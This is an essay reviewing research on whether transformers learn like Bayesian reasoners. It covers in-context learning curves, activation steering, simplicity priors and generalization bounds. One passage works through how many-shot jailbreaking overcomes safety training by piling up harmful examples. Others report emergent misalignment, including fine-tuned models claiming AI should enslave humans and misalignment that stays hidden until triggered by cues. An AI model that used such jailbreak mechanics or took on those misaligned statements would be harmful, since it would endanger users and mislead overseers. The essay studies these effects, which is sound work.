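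In *In-context learning through the Bayesian prism*, Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2024) trained transformers on several families of regression functions. According to the summary in *Learning Source Structure*, capable transformers followed the Bayesian predictor on those families and mixtures of them, but not always on functions outside them.

### Matching a posterior and computing one

Two learners can make the same average prediction while holding different beliefs. Suppose a regression has two unknown coefficients, and the only example has inputs (1, 1) and target 1. The first learner concludes that both coefficients are probably near 0.5. The second concludes that one coefficient is near 1 and the other near 0, but can't tell which is which. For the new inputs (1, −1), both predict 0 on average, but the second expects the target to be close to 1 or −1.

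*What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) uses this kind of example to argue for recovering the posterior itself. Its method, predictive Monte Carlo, samples many long continuations of a prompt from a transformer. For coin flips, the share of heads in the prompt and one continuation combined is one draw from the network's implicit posterior over the coin's bias. If the prompt is empty, the draws come from the network's implicit prior. When a transformer trained on coins with every bias equally likely was given 5 heads and 27 tails, the recovered distribution closely followed the exact posterior.

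They then applied the method to balls and urns, linear regression and Markov chains. The recovered posteriors showed both the shift from M to G with more tasks and the later return to M. For the urns, the posteriors also showed the effect of task diversity at a prompt length where ordinary comparisons of predictions had not shown it.

In a regression network trained on eight tasks, the recovered posterior matched M's on prompts from those tasks. On prompts from new tasks, it matched neither M's nor G's. Aswadi and colleagues do not know whether the network really differs from both or the method fails on those prompts. The method requires the network's continuations to become approximately exchangeable, a condition closely related to the property the older language models violated. Attempts to verify such conditions for TabPFN, a transformer that predicts entries in tables, have been inconclusive.

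Predictive Monte Carlo uses only the network's outputs, so the posterior it recovers summarises the network's behaviour. Agarwal and colleagues likewise limit their main claim to the function from inputs to outputs. A network can match a posterior without representing the hypotheses that define it. In the task with 20 paired symbols, spreading the probability evenly over the unused outputs gives the exact answer without enumerating the 2.4 × 10^18 possible pairings. For a coin with a uniform prior, it is enough to count heads and tails and add one to each.

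*Learning Source Structure* hypothesizes that transformers work in a similar way on harder sources, with attention collecting the relevant counts or other statistics and the feedforward layers turning them into a prediction suited to the prior. This would explain how a network trained by gradient descent can behave like a Bayesian without performing the sums in Bayes' rule. The paper notes that agreement in loss does not establish the hypothesis.

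Evidence about how a network computes its predictions has to come from inside the network. Aswadi and colleagues cite work by Shai and colleagues, who trained a linear readout on a transformer's internal activity and recovered the posterior over the states of a hidden Markov model. The posterior was therefore present in the activity, but a readout cannot establish that the network uses it. In their experiment on memorizing circuits, Gibson and colleagues went further by replacing the network's internal average, which changed its predictions. To test Bayes' rule in the same way, an experimenter would have to change the evidence represented inside the network by a known amount and check that the predictions change by the amount the rule requires.

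## Does the normative account hold for large language models?

The ideal-learner model of Wurgaft and colleagues requires knowledge that experimenters have about balls and urns but not about large language models. Wurgaft and colleagues knew the true task distribution and could write down and compress the two predictors, M and G. A large language model learns from web pages, books and computer code, which do not come from a known list of tasks. Nobody can list the solutions it might learn, and compressing a solution requires writing it down first.

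Researchers who study large models therefore keep the form of Bayes' rule and fit its terms to behaviour. Wurgaft and colleagues based the prior on file size, but here it is a fitted constant. A fitted prior can describe which solution a model favours but can't explain why.

In a few tasks, researchers can still list the hypotheses. In the number game, a player sees some numbers that share a hidden property, such as being multiples of ten, and judges which other numbers belong with them. Bazigaran and Sohn found in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* that a Bayesian model of this game fit people's answers better than it fit language models' answers. The language models relied more on mathematical rules and needed more examples. The difference in fit may only mean that the hypotheses in the Bayesian model suit people better.

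### Learning curves derived from Bayes' rule

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a formula for how quickly a model should learn from examples in its prompt. Suppose the examples come from a task with prior ρ₁, and the alternative task has prior ρ₂. If an example has probability P₁ under the first task and P₂ under the second, the probability of the next example after n examples is

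[ρ₁P₁^(Kn+1) + ρ₂P₂^(Kn+1)] / [ρ₁P₁^(Kn) + ρ₂P₂^(Kn)]

This is the posterior predictive, except that the fitted constant K sets how much each example counts as evidence.

For example, let the first task be "comply with harmful requests", with a prior of 0.01. Suppose a harmful answer has probability 0.9 under this task and 0.3 under the alternative, and K is 1. Each harmful example in the prompt then triples the odds for the first task. The probability that the next answer is harmful is 0.31 with no examples, 0.57 after four and 0.89 after eight. If developers made the prior a thousand times smaller, an attacker would need only six or seven more examples to cancel the effect. This may explain many-shot jailbreaking, in which a long series of harmful examples overcomes a model's safety training.

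Arora and colleagues compared the formula with three curves that have no Bayesian derivation. They tested all four on small transformers trained on Xie and colleagues' artificial documents, and on seven real language models with 1 to 405 billion weights.

| Formula | Small transformers, whole curve | Small transformers, last 95% predicted from first 5% | Real language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.028 | 0.049 | 0.163 |
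| Power law | 0.027 | 0.062 | 0.168 |
| Bounded power law | 0.027 | 0.114 | 0.164 |
| Logistic | 0.027 | 0.081 | 0.160 |

The figures are average errors relative to the average probability, so lower is better. On artificial data, the Bayesian formula extrapolated best, and the fitted priors were roughly equal, as they should have been. On real models, the four formulas did about equally well, and the figures for those models measure fit rather than extrapolation. Arora and colleagues therefore do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian learners.

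They also compared two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one of them fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller dataset) to follow instructions. Fine-tuning lowered the fitted prior for unsafe behaviour, but the behaviour still returned with enough examples. They conclude that such training changes a model's prior over tasks but leaves its knowledge of them intact. In their small transformers, however, more extensive fine-tuning also changed the fitted knowledge of the tasks, and training on pairs of preferred and rejected texts made all four formulas fit worse.

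### Shifting the odds from inside the model

An experimenter can also change a model's behaviour by steering, which means adding a fixed vector to its internal activity while it processes text. A common way to obtain the vector is to average the activity on prompts that show some trait and subtract the average on prompts that do not. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, combined steering and examples in one formula for the log-odds of a trait:

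log-odds = am + b + γN^(1−α)

Here m is the strength of the steering, N is the number of examples in the prompt, and b is the log-odds with no steering and no examples. The last term is the same slowed accumulation of evidence as in the ideal-learner model, where N was the number of training steps.

The trait becomes more likely than not when the log-odds pass zero. With invented values of b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, this takes 36 examples. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds reduces the number to 16, and steering that subtracts 2 raises it to 64.

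In the main experiments, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was asked whether it would make various statements. The prompt contained up to 128 earlier answers consistent with one of five personas, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four constants to average behaviour at some steering strengths and used them to predict it at others. The correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.98 for the probabilities and 0.97 for the number of examples at the crossover. Predicting a new persona from constants fitted to another would be a much harder test.

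The formula is a logistic regression with an adjusted scale for N, so an S-shaped curve alone is weak evidence for Bayesian updating. More specifically, the formula predicts that steering shifts the log-odds by the same amount however many examples the prompt contains, as a change in the prior would. If steering made each example count for more, its effect would grow with N. The good fit supports a constant shift. But Bigelow and colleagues derive that shift by assuming that the model represents traits as directions in its activity, so a mechanistic account predicts it too.

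Very strong steering broke the pattern, and steering had no clear effect in phi-4-mini-instruct, another small model. The formula also assumes only two possibilities, the trait and its absence. In experiments with many concepts, *Stories in Space* found that steering towards sadness also affected anger, so a fuller account would need to describe how concepts are related.

### Training a model to follow Bayes' rule

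In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) studied a task with a known ideal learner. In each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights and then sees which one the user prefers. The user's choices depend on four hidden weights, for departure time, duration, stops and price. Each weight has five possible values, so there are at most 625 combinations, few enough to apply Bayes' rule exactly.

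The experiment compared two fine-tuned copies of Gemma-2 9B. One was trained on the ideal learner's recommendations, including the mistaken ones, and the other on the user's true choices.

| Measure | Trained on the ideal learner's recommendations | Trained on the user's true choices |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the ideal learner | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Agreement if an exact calculation replaces the model's own use of its beliefs | 0.86 | 0.78 |
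| Accuracy after researchers insert a new belief | 0.77 | 0.52 |

The first row partly reflects the choice of measure, because only the first copy had practised matching the ideal learner. Its mistakes are more informative, because when it chose wrongly, it usually favoured the ideal learner's second choice over the third. Changing the order of the evidence also didn't affect how well either copy did, as Bayes' rule requires.

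For the second row, the researchers used a linear readout to estimate each model's beliefs about the user from its internal activity, then calculated the best recommendation from those beliefs. This improved the second copy's recommendations more than the first's. The first copy gained little, so it already made good use of its imperfect beliefs.

For the third row, Tsvilodub and colleagues replaced part of the activity with a pattern that represents a strong preference, such as one for cheap flights, and checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and not otherwise. The first copy usually passed, while the second was close to chance. The replacement had an effect only when it covered many positions and several layers. In later layers, the readout could still recover the belief, but changing the belief there no longer affected the recommendation. They conclude that the first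 copy uses its beliefs to some extent but is not a genuine Bayesian decision maker.

Before fine-tuning, Gemma was barely better than chance at this task. A language model can learn something close to Bayesian updating, but Gemma had not learned to apply it to this task from ordinary training on text.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on harmful data is the hardest test for both accounts. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models trained to write insecure code also behaved badly on subjects unrelated to programming. For example, some claimed that AI should enslave humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the original work used 6,000 examples of insecure code, and that the trained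 models gave misaligned answers to 20% of prompts on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training prompts requested the same code for a security course.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict emergent misalignment. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reproduced it with new datasets in three model families, including models with only 0.5 billion weights. With these datasets, as many as 99% of answers were coherent, compared with 67% in earlier work.

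Soligo and colleagues asked why models learn to be harmful in general when they could learn to be harmful only on the training topic. They first had to produce a model with the narrow solution. Adding good advice on other topics to the training data did not work, but penalizing changes in the model's behaviour on those topics did. They then compared the two solutions on three measures, as Soligo and colleagues explain in slides for a talk:

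- Efficiency is how far a solution lowers the training loss for a given size of weight change.
- Stability is how little the training loss rises when random changes disturb the solution.
- Significance is how much a solution of a given size changes the model's predictions on ordinary pretraining text.

The general solution did better on all three. Efficiency is close to the measure that Varma and colleagues used to explain grokking, and stability is related to the local learning coefficient.

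### Would a preference for simplicity have predicted this?

Suppose the training data contain only bad medical advice. The rules "give bad advice" and "give bad advice about medicine, and good advice otherwise" predict these examples equally well, so a Bayesian learner's choice depends entirely on the prior. If the second rule's extra condition takes 10 bits to write, the 2^(−K) prior favours the first rule by about 1,000 to 1.

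We could easily have argued for the opposite prediction, even though this one looks successful. Fine-tuning starts from a model that gives good advice. Relative to that model, the narrow rule changes the advice on one topic and the general rule changes it on every topic, so the narrow rule might have the shorter description. Which description is shorter depends on what the pretrained model makes easy to express, and no one had measured that before the experiment. Soligo and colleagues' measures do not solve this problem, because they require a trained example of each solution. Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that the measures lack a strong theoretical basis and that they did not test them as predictors.

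The failure of mixed training data is also hard for this account to explain. Suppose a piece of good financial advice is three times as likely under the narrow rule as under the general one. Ten examples then favour the narrow rule by about 59,000 to 1, which outweighs a prior of 1,000 to 1 for the general rule. A Bayesian learner choosing between these two rules should therefore learn the narrow one.

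*Conditional misalignment* (2026) suggests that two rules are too few. After researchers mixed in benign data, models could appear safe in standard tests but still become broadly misaligned when the prompt contained cues from the harmful training data. A Bayesian account can accommodate this only if someone thinks to include the rule "behave badly when the prompt resembles the harmful examples".

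The starting model matters more than a fixed preference for simplicity would suggest. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) applied the same insecure-code fine-tuning to versions of a model saved at different points in pretraining. Some became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction of the effect changed repeatedly over pretraining, even though the data and the two rules stayed the same. The prior could explain this only if it depended on the model's internal representations, which the paper conjectures may suddenly break or recover during pretraining.

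Some of the effects may also be artefacts. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to reverse misalignment almost immediately, but this was largely due to a difference in response length. Once the researchers removed that difference, models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

### Directions shared by different kinds of misalignment

The mechanistic account attributes emergent misalignment to structure inside the model. Soligo and colleagues found a direction in a model's activity that separates misaligned answers from aligned ones. Adding it to the original model caused broad misalignment, and removing it from fine-tuned models made them behave well again. The directions from models trained on insecure code, bad medical advice and extreme sports had cosine similarities above 0.8. Identical directions have a similarity of 1, and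 two random directions in one of these models, whose activity has 5,120 dimensions, would have a similarity close to 0.

Nadaf looked for this structure in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The model processed the same answers after prompts that described the speaker as either reckless or careful. For each of four topics, the difference in the model's activity between the two cases gave a small set of directions, and these sets overlapped far more than random sets would.

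| Treatment | Broadly misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Harmful fine-tuning | 27.7% |
| The same, with the shared directions removed from the activity throughout training | 0.0% |
| The same, with random directions removed | 27.5% |
| No fine-tuning, with the shared directions added at increasing strength | 0.0% to 45.4% |

This is strong evidence that the directions play a causal role in this model. However, removing them during training also prevented the model from learning the bad advice it was trained on, so the intervention may have blocked all kinds of harmful behaviour. Removing them after training eliminated only about a third of the misalignment.

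These results partly support a Bayesian interpretation. Nadaf contrasts two explanations. In one, the training data are evidence about what kind of author wrote them, and the model's estimate of the author affects its answers on every topic, much like the hidden concept in Xie and colleagues' theory. In the other, weight changes that help with the narrow task also happen to affect unrelated behaviour. Shared directions that exist before fine-tuning fit the first explanation better.

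Other measurements fit it less well. Nadaf expected a strong version of the first explanation to require a direction along which the loss is unusually flat, but found none. The loss was about seven times as curved along the shared directions as along random ones. This does not contradict the finding that the general solution is more stable than the narrow one, because Nadaf compared the shared directions with random ones, not with the narrow solution. Nadaf also repeated the comparison between insecure code and code for a security course. The first training step on insecure code pushed the model slightly more towards misalignment, as the first explanation predicts. After 375 steps, though, the security-course models gave misaligned answers at least as often, 4.5–8.0% of the time compared with 1.8–5.2% for the insecure-code models.

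Internal measurements can distinguish models that behave alike. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found that fine-tuning a model to play a character could change its behaviour while barely affecting its internal representation of which statements are true, whereas emergent misalignment changed that representation broadly. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activity on test questions before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards.

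An experiment on a different kind of generalization supports the mechanistic account more directly. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) used ten versions of the language model Pythia-410M whose pretraining differed only in the random seed. Each learned the same facts about invented people, cities and countries, and then had to combine pairs of facts in new ways. Their scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.54. Training a weaker version to imitate the internal activity of a better one raised its score from 0.278 to between 0.47 and 0.56. The data, the architecture and the length of the best program were the same for all ten, so they cannot explain the differences.

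### Learning from the prompt and from fine-tuning

A Bayesian learner draws the same conclusions from the same evidence however it receives that evidence. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025) gave language models the same information either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. Overall, models generalized more flexibly from the prompt, although fine-tuning sometimes did better than earlier work suggested. For instance, fine-tuned models could learn to reverse a relation when it was part of a larger body of knowledge. Models also generalized better from fine-tuning when the data included conclusions that a model had drawn in context.

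No single prior and updating rule can therefore describe both learning from prompts and fine-tuning. One could give each its own prior, but then a formula fitted to learning from prompts, such as that of Arora and colleagues, might not predict the result of fine-tuning.

### Forecasts made before training

By 2026, researchers could forecast some results of fine-tuning without measuring how simple the possible solutions were. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). The task was to predict whether a given dataset would noticeably increase a given kind of misbehaviour in a given model.

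Their best forecaster uses a language model to read the dataset and rate how coherently it encourages the misbehaviour in question and how strongly it encourages misbehaviour of any kind. A logistic regression combines these ratings with how often that misbehaviour emerged in other training runs and how often the model showed it beforehand. In tests on new datasets and more capable models, about 80% of the time this forecaster gave a higher probability to a case where misbehaviour increased than to one where it did not. Frontier language models that made the forecast directly did so 48–65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

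Like Bayes' rule, the method combines a base rate with evidence from the data. But the base rate comes from counting the results of earlier training runs, so the method's success does not support a prior based on simplicity. The method forecasts multiple-choice answers after training on 1,000 examples, and it is unclear how well these forecasts carry over to open conversation.

*From Data to Behavior* (2026) used the model's activity before fine-tuning to forecast its behaviour afterwards. In one case, it correctly predicted that an unintended behaviour would become more common, but it forecast a rate of 23.2% when the actual rate was 63.4%. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) predicted test scores with a typical error of 1.47 percentage points across 370 new training runs. It used features of the data and a short trial run, so part of the training had already taken place.

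Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained models to give unsafe advice on one topic and measured how often the models did so on others. After converting each rate into a position on a bell curve, they found that the rates on the training topic and on another topic lay close to a straight line. This pattern held across several families of models. Lines fitted to some models predicted the rates for others, with a median R² of 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy. These predictions require the rate on the training topic, which an experimenter can measure only after fine-tuning.

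Changing the learning rate or weight decay mostly moved models along the same line, but changing which layers were trained altered the line. Unsafe advice spread less to other topics when only the last three layers were trained than when only the first three were. A simplicity prior based on program length gives no reason to expect this, because the data and the two rules are the same in both cases. The mechanistic account could explain it if early layers feed into processing that many topics share, but this would not explain why sycophancy spread about equally whichever layers were trained.

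## Does a preference for simplicity explain good generalization?

A preference for simple functions, like the one Mingard, Rees and colleagues found for Boolean inputs, helps networks generalize only if the simple functions are also correct on new inputs.

Wilson uses curve fitting to illustrate how a learner can combine flexibility with a soft preference for simplicity. A polynomial of degree 15 can fit almost any small set of points, so the usual advice is to use a lower degree when data are scarce. Wilson keeps all 15 powers of x but adds a penalty that increases with the power. If the points lie on a straight line, the penalty favors a line, but if they follow a complicated curve, the higher powers improve the fit enough to outweigh their penalty. In tests with three target curves and training sets of different sizes, the penalized polynomial did at least as well as ordinary polynomials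 of degree 2 and 15.

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue that neural networks and real data share a preference for low Kolmogorov complexity. They generated number sequences from arithmetic formulas and found that the probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of its formula. Even GPT-2 networks with random weights favoured repetitive sequences. They also turned tables of data, such as flight delay records, into images with one pixel per column, and trained convolutional networks to classify them. These networks are designed for photographs, where neighbouring pixels are related, but they also did well on the tables. Goldblum and colleagues attribute this to a general preference for simple functions.

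### A bound based on file size

Wilson supports the recipe with a theorem. For error rates, it states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)]

Here h is the function the network has learned, n is the number of independent training examples, and δ is the accepted risk of an unrepresentative training set. P(h) is a prior probability for h, chosen before seeing the data. Under the 2^(−K) prior, ln(1/P(h)) is 0.693 × K. Wilson uses file size instead of K, so this term becomes 0.693 × C + 2 ln C, where C is the size of the compressed network in bits.

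If a function is chosen before seeing the data, the probability that its training error is below its true error by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). But a learner chooses its function after seeing the data, so the bound has to hold for all functions at once. The proof divides the total allowed probability of failure, δ, among the functions, giving each function h a share of δP(h). Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to this share and solving for t gives the square root. Functions with a lower prior get a smaller share, so they need a larger margin t.

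Suppose a network mislabels 2% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs and compresses to 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits. With δ = 0.05, the numerator is 5,545 + 18 + 3 = 5,566. Dividing by 100,000 and taking the square root gives 0.236. Adding the 2% training error gives 0.256, so the true error is at most about 26%.

| Network (invented sizes, except for random labels) | Compressed size | Training error | Bound on true error |
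|---|---|---|---|
| Compresses very well | 1,000 bytes | 2% | 26% |
| Compresses less well | 10,000 bytes | 2% | 76% |
| Has memorized random labels | At least 20,800 bytes | 0% | Over 100%, so no guarantee |

Like the PAC-Bayes theorem that Valle Pérez and colleagues used, this one can give a useful guarantee for true labels but not for random ones. It doesn't penalize extra weights as such, and Wilson reports that larger networks often compress to smaller files after training. The best CIFAR-10 result Wilson cites, by Lotfi and colleagues, puts the error of a network with millions of weights at no more than 16.6%.

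Such results require extreme compression. For CIFAR-10, the bound is below 100% only if the network compresses to less than about 18 kilobytes. The small Inception network of Zhang and colleagues has 1.65 million weights, which take up 6.6 megabytes at 32 bits each.

The bound is also loose for networks that fit noisy labels. If a tenth of the CIFAR-10 labels are replaced with random ones, memorizing the changes takes about 36,000 bits, so the bound for a network that fits every label is at least about 50%. The best possible predictor would mispredict only 9% of new labels produced the same way. The theorem doesn't determine where the network's error lies between these figures.

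### The missing theorem

Sterkenburg and colleagues object that explanations of this kind change the meaning of "simple". In the classical theory, simplicity is a property of a class of functions. For problems with two labels, the VC dimension measures it as the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The field's central theorem states that training error is a reliable guide to true error for every function in the class, whatever the source of the data, if and only if this dimension is finite. The guarantee gets stronger as the dimension gets smaller. A statistician who uses a class with a small VC dimension therefore gets a guarantee without assuming that the truth is simple.

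The functions in a small class don't have to be simple. A class of ten extremely complicated functions has a very low VC dimension. Conversely, the class of sine waves sin(αx) has only one adjustable parameter, α, but its VC dimension is infinite, because a fast enough wave can produce any labelling of arbitrarily large sets of points.

Networks that can fit random labels don't meet the conditions of the classical theorem. Sterkenburg and colleagues find that recent explanations replace it with an argument in three steps:

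1. Training prefers some of the functions that fit the data over others.
2. The preferred functions are smooth, have small weights or have short descriptions, so they are simple.
3. Simple functions generalize well.

Sterkenburg and colleagues mainly criticize the last step. They know of no theorem that connects any of these properties of an individual function to generalization as robustly as classical theory connects the capacity of a function class to generalization. They think calling a substantive assumption about the data "Occam's razor" makes it look like an established principle of method.

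### Simple in which language?

They also point out that how simple an individual function is depends on the language used to describe it. Suppose each input records whether two lights, A and B, are on. We could record the same information by noting instead whether the lights differ (D) and whether B is on.

| A | B | D | Function f: "A is on" | Function g: "exactly one light is on" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
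| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In a language with words for A and B, f is "A", while g needs the longer "A or B but not both". In a language with words for D and B, g is "D", and f is "D or B but not both". If light B was off in every training example, the data consist of the first two rows, and both functions fit them. A learner that prefers short descriptions will choose f in the first language and g in the second, and the two functions disagree on every new case where B is on.

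Wilson answers with the invariance theorem. A program written in one general-purpose language will run in another if we add a compiler, so the values of K in the two languages differ by at most the length of the compiler. Wilson estimates that the compiler takes up a few kilobytes at most, which is negligible compared with terabytes of data.

This is a good answer for language models but a weak one for CIFAR-10, where the length added by a change of language should be compared with the information in the labels, not the pixels. The labels contain at most 21 kilobytes. If the change added one kilobyte to the 1,000-byte network, the network's bound would rise from 26% to 35%. Ten extra kilobytes would raise it to 80%.

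### No free lunch

The example of the two lights also illustrates the no-free-lunch theorem. Four functions fit the first two rows, one for each way to label the other two. Whatever a learner predicts for those two rows, it gets both right under one function, one right under two functions, and neither right under the remaining one, so its average accuracy is 50%. Goldblum and colleagues cite David Wolpert's general result that every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen examples over all problems with two labels.

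A learner can do better only if some functions are more common than others. Suppose f is the true function 70% of the time and each of the other three is true 10% of the time. A learner that chooses f is then right about 80% of new cases, and one that chooses g is right about 20%. If the frequencies of f and g were swapped, the scores would be too. A bias is therefore useful only to the extent that it matches the problems a learner faces.

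Goldblum and colleagues reply that almost all the data in an average over all possible problems are random. The chance that a random string of labels can be shortened by 20 bits or more is at most about one in 500,000. They also prove their own version of the theorem, which shows that, given enough random labels, no classifier of limited size can do noticeably better than guessing, even on the training data. But when they used trained networks to compress real labels, they shortened those of CIFAR-10 and of most of their tabular datasets far more than would be possible for random labels.

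This convincingly answers the argument that the theorem makes general-purpose learners impossible. But it relies on the observation that simple labellings are much more common in real data than they would be by chance, and it doesn't explain why they are.

### Does the compression bound fill the gap?

Wilson's bound looks like the theorem that Sterkenburg and colleagues could not find. It applies to an individual network and does not assume that the world is simple. A badly chosen prior makes the bound loose but not invalid.

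Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that the bound is tight only if some function that fits the data has a short description, and whether one does depends on the learning problem. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, adds that the guarantee holds for any language chosen before seeing the data. In the lights example, choosing the language with a word for D would give as strong a guarantee for g as the other language gives for f. Sterkenburg quotes a textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, which concludes that "there is no inherent generalizability difference between hypotheses".

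The bound works because there are few short descriptions. Fewer than 2^(k+1) descriptions have at most k bits, so in any language the functions with short descriptions form a small class, and small classes have generalization guarantees. A calculation by Goldblum and colleagues shows that simplicity plays no part in these guarantees. In their example, an engineer tests 100 million models on 20,000 examples and keeps the best. If every model has the same prior, 10^(−8), the bound limits the gap between validation error and true error to 2.4% with 99% confidence. (They print 3.4% because they leave out the 2 in the denominator.) The bound holds however complicated the models are, as long as the engineer lists them in advance.

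I think the objection is too strong if it means that no theorem connects the description length of an individual network to its error. If a network fits 50,000 photographs and compresses to 1,000 bytes in a language chosen beforehand, such a theorem explains why it also succeeds on new photographs from the same source. The theorem doesn't explain why the labels of photographs have such a short description.

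The classical theory also needs a fact about the data to explain accuracy. A small class ensures that training error and true error are close, but both will be high if the class contains no good function. Sterkenburg and colleagues accept this and claim only that the classical advice is sound without such a fact. Sterkenburg argues that giving up some fit for a simpler class is a good strategy even when the truth is complicated, because it limits overfitting while data are scarce. This defence does not apply to a network that fits its training data perfectly, because it has not given up any fit.

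### Why would simple functions suit real data?

Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several ways to explain the match. The most general is that the world is simple. The philosopher Eddy Chen proposes, as a basic principle of inductive reasoning, that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. Sterkenburg and colleagues think this metaphysical assumption is too strong to be credible at that level of generality. They also note that the success of machine learning may be evidence that the world is simple, but the aim here is to explain that success. Even if the laws of physics are short, a rule for telling cats from dogs may not be, because it depends on the details of evolution and on how people use the words.

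Another possibility is that people make the data simple when they choose the categories, discard unclear examples and store everything in a standard format. This can happen without anyone adding particular patterns by hand, as when an image classifier receives only raw pixel values. The explanation is plausible for CIFAR-10, with its ten familiar classes, but much less so for internet text, which people did not write to train models. Researchers could test it by collecting images from the same source with less selection and checking whether the labels become harder to compress.

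The match may instead hold only in particular domains. Batterman and Woodward argue that deep networks are well suited to finding the characteristic statistical structure of natural images, which includes correlations among many pixels and patterns that recur at different scales. In a 2025 paper, Teney and colleagues trace the usual simplicity bias to ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. They found this bias close to ideal for classifying images but inadequate for other tasks, such as learning from data in tables.

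This does not necessarily contradict the results of Goldblum and colleagues, who showed that convolutional networks do well on tabular data but did not show that a different bias would do worse. But it is evidence against the idea that one preference for simplicity is best everywhere, as is the poor performance of Mingard's networks on very complex Boolean targets. The local explanation seems most promising to me because researchers can measure the structure of a domain and check whether changing it changes how well networks generalize. Its drawback is that simplicity is no longer a general explanation, so each domain needs its own explanation.

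### What an ideal universal predictor adds

Solomonoff induction seems to offer a prior that does not depend on the domain. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed predicting a sequence by averaging over all the programs that could have produced it, with more weight on shorter programs. Wilson describes this as a formal model of an ideal learning system. If a predictor has weight w in such an average, the average's total loss on any sequence exceeds that predictor's by at most log₂(1/w) bits. With a weight of 2^(−20), the excess is at most 20 bits, however long the sequence.

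Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, doubts that Solomonoff's method helps to explain real networks, partly because of an argument that goes back to Hilary Putnam. Given any computable predictor, we can build a sequence it will never learn. At each step, we ask the predictor for its probabilities and write down a bit to which it gives a probability of at most one half. A short program that runs the predictor can produce this sequence, so another program could predict it perfectly. Therefore, no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. Solomonoff's method can, but no computer can carry it out, and every computable approximation loses this guarantee. A trained network is computable, so it must have a bias that suits some sequences and not others.

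The choice of language also affects this guarantee. If switching to another universal machine adds a 1,000-byte compiler, the weight of 2^(−20) could fall to 2^(−8,020), and the guarantee would then allow 8,020 bits of extra loss. A predictor would lose that much by giving even odds on each of 8,020 bits that another predictor knew in advance. Sterkenburg notes that for any particular sequence, a suitable choice of machines can make the difference as large as we like.

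Simplicity also may not be responsible for the guarantee. The proof requires only that every predictor in the pool has positive weight. Sterkenburg cites a theorem showing that we can construct the same family of predictors from inputs whose probabilities don't simply halve with each additional bit, so the link between short programs and high probability depends partly on how we describe the family.

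Some researchers nevertheless treat Solomonoff induction as a gold standard that practical methods approximate. Sterkenburg objects that for any computable method, we can find a universal machine and a limit on computation that make the method count as an approximation. Calling a transformer an approximation of Solomonoff induction is therefore uninformative unless we specify the machine beforehand and measure how close the transformer comes.

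### Predicting a choice and explaining its success

The normative account can still predict which solution a network will learn, given a good estimate of the network's prior. This is true even if the prior doesn't fit the world, as was the case for the chaotic networks in the Boolean experiment.

In Wurgaft and colleagues' experiments, the account can also explain why the choice succeeds, because the generalizing predictor G has the right prior for new tasks by construction. For photographs or text, it can explain why a network prefers one function to another, but explaining why the preferred function is right requires a separate theory of the data.

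The mechanistic account has the same limitation. The circuit that Nanda and colleagues found gives correct answers to new sums because the experimenters used modular addition to produce all the answers. A complete description of an image classifier's circuits would show how it labels a new photograph, but we would still need to know something about photographs to explain why the label is usually correct.

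## Does a model that predicts behaviour also explain it?

Psychologists disagreed about normative explanations of the human mind long before anyone applied them to transformers. In one of the disputed experiments, from 2006, Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum told each student a man's age (18, 39, 61, 83 or 96) and asked how long he would live. On this and several other questions, the students' predictions often matched those of an ideal Bayesian learner given the real distribution of the quantity being predicted, such as human lifespans.

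A simplified version shows why the result is hard to interpret. Suppose men die at 60, 75 or 90, with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and we are equally likely to meet a man at any age in his life. If he is 61, Bayes' rule gives 75 a probability of 0.71 and 90 a probability of 0.29, so the median prediction is 75. If he is 83, the prediction is 90. A student who has heard that men live to about 75 might give that answer for anyone younger and add a few years for anyone older. The student would give nearly the same answers without using a distribution of life spans or Bayes' rule.

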